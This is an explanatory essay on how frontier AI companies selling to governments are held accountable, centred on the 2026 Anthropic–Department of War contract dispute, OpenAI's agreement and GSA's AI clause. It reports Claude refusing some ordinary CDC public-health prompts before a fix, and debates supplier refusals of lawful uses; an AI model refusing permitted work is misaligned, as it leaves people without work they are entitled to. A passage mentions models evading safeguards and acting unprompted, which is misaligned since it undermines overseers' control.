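# How frontier AI companies that sell to governments answer to officials, courts, boards, investors, customers and their own published principles

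## What accountability means, and to whom a frontier AI company owes it

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are the best-known American examples, and all four have sold to the US military. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million to each of them. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini in the department's AI portal by the end of August 2026.

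A frontier AI company that sells to governments answers to several parties. Officials buy from it and can sometimes give it orders. Courts apply the law to it. It also has a board, investors, other customers, and a public that has read its published promises about what its models will and will not do. These parties often want the same thing, but they sometimes conflict. In 2026, a disagreement over contract terms between Anthropic and the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) went to court. Sorting out such claims requires a fairly strict definition of accountability, because a loose one covers almost anything a critic might want from a powerful organisation.

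### A relation between an actor and a forum

Most scholars of public administration now start from a narrow definition of accountability proposed by Mark Bovens of Utrecht University. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it instead as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist.

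Suppose a ministry uses a model to sort benefit claims, and the model starts rejecting valid ones. If the contract has the right clauses, the company must tell the ministry what it knew about the fault and why it released the model anyway. Officials can ask for the test results, reject the explanation and cancel the contract. This arrangement has all of Bovens's elements of accountability. If the company only posted a report on its website, and nobody could question the company about it, that would be transparency, which Bovens treats as only a precondition of accountability. It would be participation if the ministry only consulted claimants before buying the model.

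Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because it distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He doesn't require the consequences to be formal (bad publicity counts) or the forum to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI laboratories. It proposes that each laboratory record who approved every consequential decision, but concedes that the record alone provides only answerability. For accountability, the explanation must be able to lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction.

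Accountability differs from responsibility, liability and control. Responsibility means having a duty or having brought about a result, and an engineer can be responsible for a flaw that nobody ever asks about. Liability is legal exposure to a penalty or damages. A company can settle a claim without explaining anything, and a minister can lose office over a failure for which no court would award damages. Control, in Bovens's phrase, means "having power over" someone, and it includes orders, financial incentives and laws that steer conduct in advance. Accountability comes mostly afterwards, and Bovens regards it as one form of control among several. A department that can dictate how a supplier's model works therefore has control over the supplier, even if nobody has explained anything to the department.

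Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of accountability in the literature, argues that describing it in terms of actors and forums obscures how it differs from other constraints on power. This criticism has some force for companies, because a firm that fears losing customers to a rival behaves more carefully but may never explain itself to its customers. The remedy is to apply Bovens's test in full, asking whether each party can demand an explanation and do something about a bad one.

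### Four kinds of accountability

Bovens's definition covers both drill sergeants and supreme courts, so it helps to sort accountability relationships by how they work. The usual scheme comes from Romzek and Dubnick's *Accountability in the Public Sector* (1987), a study of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It distinguishes bureaucratic, legal, professional and political accountability. The four types differ in whether control comes from inside or outside the organisation and in how tight it is, as Imperial explains in *Accountability*, a set of university lecture notes.

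Under bureaucratic accountability, superiors within an organization give orders and closely supervise the subordinates who carry them out. Control is just as tight under legal accountability, but it comes from an outside party that can impose formal sanctions or enforce a contract. Under professional accountability, managers defer to expert employees, who expect to answer for their work but want latitude in doing it. Under political accountability, control is external and loose, and the organization responds to its constituents, whether voters or elected officials.

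A company that sells to a defence ministry has a legal relationship with it, not a bureaucratic one. The ministry can insist on what the contract provides, but it needs another legal power to demand anything more. Officials who have spent their careers in a chain of command may still expect a supplier to obey them as their staff do. The company's engineers tend to think in professional terms and expect others to defer to their knowledge of what the model can reliably do.

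The *Challenger* disaster is a warning about what can happen when professional accountability loses out to other kinds. Romzek and Dubnick contend that NASA's efforts to meet legitimate political and bureaucratic demands distracted it from the professional standards that had been its strength in the 1960s. They also thought the reforms after the accident were as likely to deepen the problem as to cure it. This is an interpretation of a single disaster, offered as a supplement to the official inquiry's technical and managerial findings. It cannot show that more deference to engineers would have saved the crew, but it does show that a forum's demands can do damage even when they are legitimate.

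### Multiple accountabilities disorder

Romzek (2015), in *Living Accountability*, traces her interest in the subject to a city administrator who received a professional award at lunch and lost his job at that evening's city commission meeting. He had several sets of people to please and could not please them all. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, calls the organisational version of this problem "multiple accountabilities disorder". Koppell distinguishes five meanings of accountability (transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness) and argues that the conflicting expectations they create make organisations less effective. An organisation with the disorder tries to please every audience and ends up with a watered-down compromise that satisfies none.

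Koppell's case is ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which administers the internet's address directory. In its first years, its leaders faced heavy criticism from people who expected incompatible things of it. Part of the trouble was that ICANN was both the global manager of the naming system and a California nonprofit corporation. Gunnarson, in *California Law Is No Impediment to Holding ICANN Accountable*, describes how it frustrated governments, businesses, campaigning organisations and ordinary users alike. According to *ICANN Inc*, private corporations ordinarily answer to their shareholders or members, to competition, and to outside regulators or courts, but ICANN answered to none of these. It responded to complaints by adding opportunities for public comment, review and participation. In Bovens's terms, comment and participation are not accountability,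 because they carry no judgment or consequences.

A frontier AI company resembles ICANN in being a private corporation with power of public importance, but unlike ICANN it is subject to all three of the ordinary corporate checks. ICANN's critics had trouble finding anyone who could hold it to account, whereas several parties can hurt an AI company that sells to governments, and they can do so for opposite reasons in the same week.

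Having many forums produces conflict less often than Koppell's label suggests. For *Conflictual Accountability* (2021), Schillemans, Overman and colleagues invited the heads of 1,096 government agencies in seven countries to take a survey, and 496 completed it. Almost all felt accountable to many forums, but only about half thought those forums wanted conflicting things. Conflict was more common at large agencies and at those with regulatory tasks, and where it occurred, ministries sent more senior people to meetings. The survey recorded perceptions, cannot establish causes, and covered agencies rather than companies, but it suggests that the number of forums matters less than whether their demands are compatible. Schillemans and colleagues also cite research on how having several forums can benefit decision-makers by pushing them to take in more information and weigh more values. They describe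 the opposite failure to ICANN's, too, in which an organisation puts one claim above all others, with results that can be disastrous.

### How a government buys a frontier model

What a government can demand from a supplier depends a good deal on how it bought the model. The simplest route is a direct contract under ordinary procurement rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that statutes and two sets of federal regulations govern most defence purchases. These rules cover how an agency invites bids, compares them and sets a fair price, and a losing bidder can protest the award.

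Much of the early frontier AI work was instead done under what American law calls an "other transaction", a binding agreement for research, for a prototype, or for production that follows a successful prototype. These agreements are exempt from many procurement rules. Anthropic described its 2025 award as a two-year prototype agreement of this kind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the department can use the prototype authority for projects of up to $500 million, and can go higher if its leadership finds in writing that the work is essential to critical national security objectives and informs Congress. A $200 million ceiling is therefore well below the ordinary limit. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for purchasing officials, lists the ways to qualify. One is for a "non-traditional" defence contractor to take a significant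 part, which suits firms that built their business on commercial sales.

Such agreements are attractive because they are faster and leave more room to negotiate. The department recorded 496 actions under them in fiscal year 2017 and 4,391 in 2022. The *Defense Primer* notes that the exemptions also remove rules meant to promote transparency, accountability and competition. Ethics and national security requirements still apply, and Congress receives regular reports, but outside review is weaker. The Government Accountability Office, which hears protests against ordinary awards, can generally review only whether the agency was right to use such an agreement at all, and other challenges are scattered among different courts. Few standard clauses apply, so more also depends on the terms the two sides write into the agreement.

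A government can also get a model through an intermediary. According to Anthropic's announcement, Palantir, a defence software contractor, had integrated Claude into work on classified networks, and versions of Claude built for national security customers ran on Amazon's cloud infrastructure. CDAO described similar channels for the whole military: an Army workspace on the Ask Sage platform, models inside data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, and joint buying with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. The developer may then have no contract with the office that uses its model. In that case its usage policy, the written rules on what customers may not do, binds the office only if the intermediary's contract includes those rules.

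Any of these routes can involve classified deployment, which changes who can see what happens. Romzek observes, in discussing elections, that accountability is hollow without information about performance. The same holds for a court, an investor or a newspaper reader trying to judge how a military uses a model on a secret network. Even basic business records can be hard to get. The Intercept had to sue for documents on the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

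### Customer, regulator and sovereign

A government deals with an AI company in three roles and has different powers in each.

As a customer, the government can ask a company for any term, the company can decline, and if they fail to agree the government can buy elsewhere. Once they have signed, each side can hold the other to the contract. As a regulator, the government applies rules that a legislature has authorised, normally to every company of a given type, whether or not that company sells to the state. As a sovereign, the government can issue a binding order, which rests on a legal power and carries a penalty for refusal, and it may direct that order at a single firm in the name of national defence.

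These roles overlap because the same officials may act in more than one of them. A purchasing officer's demand is an offer that the company may refuse, but it may carry more weight when the officer's superiors could also restrict the company's other business. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments also depend on the AI companies they regulate, for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. This gives regulators reasons to be lenient with a supplier, even though the government can also use its sovereign powers to put pressure on it. It therefore helps a company to know which power stands behind an official demand. A company that mistakes a negotiating position for a command gives up something it could have kept, while one that treats a command as negotiable may break the law.

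### The six forums

Bovens listed forums for public bodies, so a company needs a somewhat different list. Some of the forums on it are also actors. Executives answer to the board, for instance, but directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and in a public benefit corporation they must also weigh a stated public purpose. Commercial customers exert much of their influence by leaving, which punishes a company without necessarily making it explain itself. The public has the weakest position. It can ask why a company departed from its published principles, but unless a law or contract gives those principles force, any penalty beyond embarrassment must come from another forum.

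| Forum | Source of its claim | What it can demand | Its sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | A contract when it buys; statutes and other legal powers when it regulates or commands | Performance of the contract, compliance with rules and binding orders, information | Ending the contract, exclusion from future purchases, fines, prosecution |
| Courts | Constitutions, statutes, contracts and precedent, once someone brings a case | Evidence, legal reasons, obedience to rulings | Damages, injunctions, penalties for contempt |
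| Board | Corporate law and the company's charter | Reports and explanations from executives, a say in major decisions | Overruling or dismissing executives |
| Investors | Share ownership, corporate and securities law, investment agreements | Honest disclosure, loyal and careful directors, votes on certain matters | Voting against directors where they have the votes, lawsuits, selling shares or withholding new money |
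| Customers | Contracts and consumer law | The promised service, answers when it fails | Taking their business elsewhere, claims for refunds or damages |
| The public | The company's published principles, and any law that gives them force | Reasons for departing from those principles | Bad publicity, loss of trust, pressure on legislators, regulators and customers |

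## Government as customer: who decides what the model may be used for

The contract determines what a government may do with a model it buys. In 2026, the US Department of War tried to settle this for all its AI suppliers with an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, whatever the supplier's usage policy says. The request sounds modest, since few companies would want to defend a right to obstruct lawful work. How much control a supplier loses depends on which lawful uses it had prohibited and whether it could have enforced those limits anyway.

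### Where a limit on use can sit

A developer can limit what people do with a model through training, software that monitors the model as it runs, or a written usage policy.

In training, the developer rewards some responses and discourages others until the model declines certain requests by itself. Because this behavior is part of the model, it remains even when the model runs on a network the developer can't reach. The refusals are crude because the model has little information beyond the text it is given. A question about how a pathogen spreads reads much the same whether it comes from a public health laboratory or from someone planning an attack.

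Monitoring software works from outside the model, using programs called classifiers that score inputs and outputs for risk and, in some set-ups, block them. A developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the model, but needs access to the machines that run it.

A usage policy is a promise by the customer. It can make distinctions that are hard to build into software, such as between watching foreigners and watching Americans. But it works only if customers keep it, or if the supplier can detect and respond to violations.

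Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, has all three kinds of limit. But since March 2025 the department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that ran on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Its safeguards differed from the commercial model's, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the 27 August ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought after its talks with the department failed. Claude Gov's monitoring software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't intervene. The usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, though it had always prohibited mass surveillance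 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

Anthropic also can't alter a Claude model or shut it down after deployment. It can only train a new model to replace the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it for use. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, concludes that the company can influence the department's uses only before deployment. This is a litigant's account, but the government gave the district court no evidence against it. So on a classified network, training was the only one of the three limits that worked without the customer's cooperation. Anthropic had already adapted that training for this customer, so that Claude Gov would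 handle classified material that the commercial model may refuse.

A contractual limit is also hard to enforce on a network that the supplier can't see. The department's platform partners had agreed to the usage policy, so Anthropic would have had to find out about a breach and then raise it with an intermediary. Even asking questions was risky. An Anthropic executive commented to one of the department's software vendors about the use of Claude in a military operation. The court found nothing to show whether the executive's concern was about reliability, law or morals, and the department identified no attempt to stop the use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the company had no objection to it. Officials still counted the episode among their reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat. If a supplier can't ask about use without giving offence, the limit depends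 almost entirely on the customer's good faith.

A contractual restriction still has some value, because government lawyers read contracts and most officials would rather not breach one knowingly. The department was determined to get the two restrictions removed, which suggests that its people took them seriously.

### The refusals at the CDC

Limits trained into a model have the opposite weakness, because they also apply to customers nobody meant to restrict. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to give the CDC a model suited to its mission and expertise.

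The government's lawyers later cited this incident repeatedly. The district court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The incident is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic obstructs government work. It is better evidence that permission to use a model for a task doesn't guarantee that the model will perform it. An any-lawful-use term would have given the CDC a contractual right to ask its questions, but the model would have kept refusing them until somebody changed the set-up.

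### The negotiation, July 2025 to February 2026

For more than a year, Anthropic's restrictions didn't trouble the department. They were in force when the department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025.

The dispute began that autumn, in September by Anthropic's account, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its whole workforce. The department told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

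Anthropic gave different reasons for the two. On weapons, it argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and that a mistake might kill American service members or civilians. A better model could make this argument obsolete. The argument about surveillance was mainly about the law. Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", in ways that legislators had not foreseen. A use might therefore be lawful only because no legislature had yet considered it. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the person using it had intended.

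From 4 December, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanging draft contract language. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Anthropic denies asking for such a role, and the district court found no evidence that the company had tried to restrict the chain of decision beyond its usage policy.

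Both accounts could be largely true. To a supplier, offering to consider exceptions makes a flat ban more flexible. A commander may well prefer a flat ban, which he can at least plan around, to a permission that depends on reaching someone at the company.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the department buys AI services, not only Anthropic's. In one subsection he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Michael now had a written instruction from his superior and was no longer free to trade the clause away on his own. The talks continued, and in an email of 15 January Amodei explained Anthropic's proposals in detail and said they came from its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in its operations.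 He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

By then, both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject in an interview with *The New York Times* on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department wouldn't "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

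Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute on securing supplies for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

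Until then the department had bargained as an ordinary customer would, by insisting on a term and mentioning competitors. Hegseth's two threats went beyond that. The court later observed that they also contradicted each other, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do, and that the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The designation and the lawsuits over it followed within days.

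### What other suppliers accepted

On 28 February, OpenAI announced that it had reached its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes several of the agreement's clauses, which companies and defence ministries normally keep private. The department may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The announcement also sets out three red lines, two of which match Anthropic's. OpenAI rules out using its system for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

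The published clauses are narrower than the red lines. The weapons clause forbids the system to direct weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the clause doesn't forbid it. The same clause requires rigorous testing before AI is deployed in autonomous systems, which suggests that the contract doesn't rule out such deployment altogether. The original surveillance clause prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, also by reference to existing legal authorities.

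OpenAI and the department strengthened the surveillance wording on 2 March. The added text prohibits intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought on the open market, which general references to the law might not have covered. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

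OpenAI relies more on technical controls than on contract wording. Its models run only in the cloud, where the company operates and updates its own classifiers, and its security-cleared engineers and researchers stay involved. It supplies nothing to run on hardware in the field, such as drones. OpenAI believes autonomous weapons would need a model on board, so models supplied under a cloud-only contract can't power them.

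| Where the limit sits | Claude Gov before the dispute | OpenAI's classified deployment, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic set it before delivery and could not change a deployed model | OpenAI supplies only models with safety training |
| Monitoring software | It recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and could not block anything | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers |
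| Written terms | They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | They allow all lawful purposes, with exceptions that lean on existing law and policy |

On this comparison, Anthropic insisted on wording it could not enforce, while OpenAI conceded much of the wording but kept its technical safeguards. OpenAI argues that its arrangement protects the shared red lines better. Amodei took the opposite view in an internal memo that reached the press, calling the reported safety layer "safety theater". Each was judging a direct competitor, so neither view carries much weight alone. Software that the supplier runs, on traffic it can see, ought to be a stronger safeguard than an unmonitored promise. But it can catch only what a classifier can recognise, and a request to summarise a list of names and addresses doesn't show where the list came from or how the summary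 will be used.

The agreement lets the department use the system for every lawful purpose, but it also lets OpenAI keep "full discretion" over its safety software. At some point that software will presumably block something the department considers lawful, and the published clauses do not resolve that conflict. A supplier that can stop a query during an operation has something much closer to a veto than Anthropic ever had. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that everyone was trying to answer why the Pentagon had accepted restrictions from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. One plausible answer is that OpenAI accepted the wording the memorandum required, and most of its exceptions could pass for restatements of the law.

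In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, lists them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They agreed to put their AI on the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use", a phrase that doesn't show which of them negotiated exceptions like OpenAI's. Some of the eight develop models, while others mainly supply chips or cloud computing and lose less by giving up limits on what a model may do. The agreements do show that Hegseth was right about the market, since the department could get the capability it wanted without accepting Anthropic's terms. Any supplier considering holding out now knows how many others have signed.

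### The clause for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies started much as the Pentagon did but have since moved in the opposite direction. Many of them buy software through standing contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates for the whole government. The rule for commercial products under these contracts normally favours the supplier. The government typically gets only the rights in the supplier's standard commercial licence, so far as federal law permits, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. This gives some support to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's claim in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that "all lawful use" is highly unusual language.

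GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause, would have reversed the rule. The agency issued it on 6 March, a week after Anthropic's deadline ran out. Suppliers would have had to grant an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also have barred systems from refusing to "produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It specified that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

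These sentences would have affected each kind of limit differently. The licence would have overridden the usage policy. The ban on refusals would have covered filters that work while the model runs, as Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) pointed out. Refusals that came from training would still have been allowed, even where a discretionary policy had shaped the training. The draft didn't define "discretionary policies", so a supplier whose model declined a request could have argued that the refusal came from training, and an agency would have struggled to disprove this. The draft also let an agency and a supplier agree to revise the licence terms for a particular order.

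Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a new draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) found in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it dropped both the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. The draft limited the government's licence to the purposes and work defined in the contract or order, and to the features the supplier sold commercially. An agency would get the same product as other customers, including its refusals.

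GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, effective 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* both describe the changes since June, and neither mentions a return of the March language on lawful purposes or refusals. The clause still overrides supplier policies that conflict with it, but it now contains much less that a usage policy could conflict with.

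The government mostly kept the ability to test a model and to stop using it. It may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it may suspend use at any time. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier had dealt with the problem. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially weakens a model's guardrails or makes its output less truthful. An agency that dislikes a refusal can stop using the model, but it has no general right to have the model answer.

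A company may now sell the same model to two parts of one government on opposite principles. By default, the military may use it for anything the law allows, while a civilian agency buying under GSA's clause may use it only for what the contract describes.

### Three hard cases for "any lawful use"

People who favour the phrase often assume that what the law allows is already settled. For much government work it is, and the term then rightly stops a supplier from second-guessing a payroll office or a logistics command. The term works less well when people dispute what the law allows, when the government has decided that in secret, or when the concern is about something other than legality.

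When a contract allows lawful uses and the legality of a use is disputed, the agency's own lawyers will in practice decide whether to go ahead, because they know about the use and the supplier probably doesn't. For example, an agency might buy location records from a data broker and ask a model to work out which Americans attended a series of protests, before any court has ruled on the programme. Some lawyers would argue that the agency needs a warrant, and others that anybody may buy what is for sale. A supplier that did find out could claim a breach of contract, but it would have to win that unsettled legal argument.

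If a contract names a prohibited use, such as tracking Americans with purchased data, the supplier need only show that it happened. OpenAI's addition of 2 March names such a use and is probably the most valuable sentence in the published agreement. Its weakness is that it covers only "deliberate" tracking. If an analyst studies a foreign network and the model also collects data on thousands of Americans, the analyst has arguably not tracked anyone deliberately. Anthropic had warned about a similar accident, in which the model collects more than the user intended.

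Secret legal opinions pose a harder problem. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency intercepted some Americans' international communications without warrants, under a presidential programme that the Justice Department had approved in classified opinions. Officials who relied on those opinions could say in good faith that the programme was lawful. A supplier whose contract allowed any lawful use would not have known that there was anything to object to, and the contract would have given it no ground for objecting.

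OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so a later change would not widen what the department may do. But the published clauses give a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons, not for "applicable law" or "Department policy". Even if the contract fixed the text of all these laws, a gap would remain, because a secret legal opinion typically changes how a law is interpreted, not its text. OpenAI's cleared staff might notice a strange pattern of use, but a security clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see every programme or the legal advice behind it.

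A lawful use can still be a bad idea if the model does it unreliably. Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare largely for this reason. Requiring a use to be lawful doesn't in itself test whether a model can distinguish a combatant from a farmer with a shovel. Other rules may require testing for this, such as the testing requirement in OpenAI's contract. The any-lawful-use term gives the decision to the customer, which knows the mission, even though it is the supplier that knows how the model fails.

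The arrangement can work if the supplier's knowledge reaches the people who decide. Amodei tried to pass it on in his emails but failed to persuade. The bill that Vincent described in October, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the department about safeguards their models had evaded and actions the models had taken unprompted, and to report newly discovered material vulnerabilities within seven days. The department could still go ahead after receiving this information, but it could no longer claim it hadn't been told.

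## Should a supplier be able to refuse lawful government uses?

Anthropic's critics in and around the government had an objection that would hold even if its two restrictions were sensible. In a democracy, they argued, a company has no business setting such limits on the armed forces at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Decisions about force and surveillance belong to officials who answer to voters.
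- A restriction on how officials may use a model moves part of those decisions to a private company.
- So a supplier should accept every lawful use or leave.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters in February 2026 that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and people comply (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). He said he would not let a company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Hegseth made the same point more angrily when he announced the supply chain risk designation, writing that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces.

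The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, developed the argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, went further, writing that a company that sells to the military and markets itself as indispensable cannot then claim the right to decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

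Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, argued in a post that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes that even a harmless-looking exception needs interpreting. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone must decide what counts as autonomous and whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defence. A supplier that helps decide these questions, even with good intentions, has a continuing role in military decisions.

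### What a refusal decides

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that elected government should decide when to use force, but the Department of War is only one part of that government. Michael's account of how rules are made began with Congress, whereas the any-lawful-use requirement came from a memorandum by Hegseth. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that Congress has imposed some reporting requirements but hasn't set substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reported that Democratic senators and at least one Republican wanted the department to withdraw its ultimatum and insisted that Congress take part in the debate. Anthropic was therefore resisting the executive branch on a question Congress had mostly left open. This gives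 the company no authority of its own, but it weakens the claim that the department was simply speaking for the voters.

Declining to sell something is also different from directing a military operation. A shipyard that turns down a submarine contract hasn't set naval strategy, because the navy can still order the submarine from someone else. Rozenshtein's example is at the other extreme, with Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 fighter and then telling the Pentagon which missions it could fly. Anthropic's restrictions fall between the two. They applied to kinds of use rather than particular missions, and officials knew about them from the start, but they also limited what officials could do with a product they already had.

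The answer depends mostly on whether the supplier sets a general rule or judges each case. Under a rule, commanders know that they can't use a particular tool for a particular purpose, and they can plan accordingly. A supplier that judges each case does take part in operations, which is why Michael emphasized his claim that the department would have had to telephone for exceptions. Luckey is right that vague wording can turn a rule into a series of judgments. That is a good reason to draft rules narrowly and let a court interpret them, but it isn't a reason to reject all restrictions.

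The department's allies also underrate how ordinary supplier terms are. Four technology groups, filing as Industry Trade Associations (2026), noted in a court brief supporting Anthropic that Congress has for over thirty years told agencies to buy commercial technology wherever practicable, and that such purchases traditionally use commercial terms. These groups represent companies that want to keep selling that way, and most commercial licences have nothing to do with killing or spying. Still, it is hard to say a supplier's terms usurp the government's authority when elected legislators told agencies to buy on that basis.

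Officials can agree to a limit, so a supplier need not choose between accepting every lawful use and leaving. An official who signs a contract containing a restriction is exercising public authority, as the department did in July 2025. Successors who regret the agreement can end it.

### Does it matter that the product is already embedded?

AFPI answers that a government's dependence on a supplier changes what the supplier may claim. The department did depend on Anthropic. Michael said he was shocked to discover how much, Fortune (2026) reported. Removing Claude could take months, according to an earlier Fortune (2026) article, because contractors such as Palantir had built it into defence work. The trade associations add that companies have used Claude to write code that they cannot cleanly remove from their products or, in many cases, even identify.

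A supplier gains leverage after signing a contract as the government comes to depend on it, and a company that used this leverage to win new concessions would deserve AFPI's criticism. But here the restrictions were in place from the start, and the department wanted to change the terms.

Dependence also makes a supplier's departure more harmful. A military that relies on a model for intelligence analysis and planning would lose far more if the supplier left suddenly than if it banned two uses. An embedded supplier therefore seems to owe its customer notice and help in moving to a replacement. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, repeated his earlier offer of such help and promised to keep the models available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as the move required. Thayer's version of the argument allows such an exit, but under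 O'Neill's, read literally, a company that had become important enough could neither restrict a use nor withdraw the product.

### Who judges what is lawful?

The argument depends on what counts as lawful, and the executive branch often decides that for itself, sometimes in secret. Amodei gave the example of the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine records that may each reveal little into a picture of anyone's life, and can do this for millions of people at once. Rozenshtein adds that surveillance statutes written before AI now permit far more than they used to.

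Ben Thompson of Stratechery sided against Anthropic but concedes a good deal. He recalls that the National Security Agency has been "aggressive and creative" in reading surveillance law, and says one might have hoped that telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's. He also observes that many apparent safeguards were only practical limits. Watching everyone was too much work, so nobody needed to forbid it, and AI removes that work.

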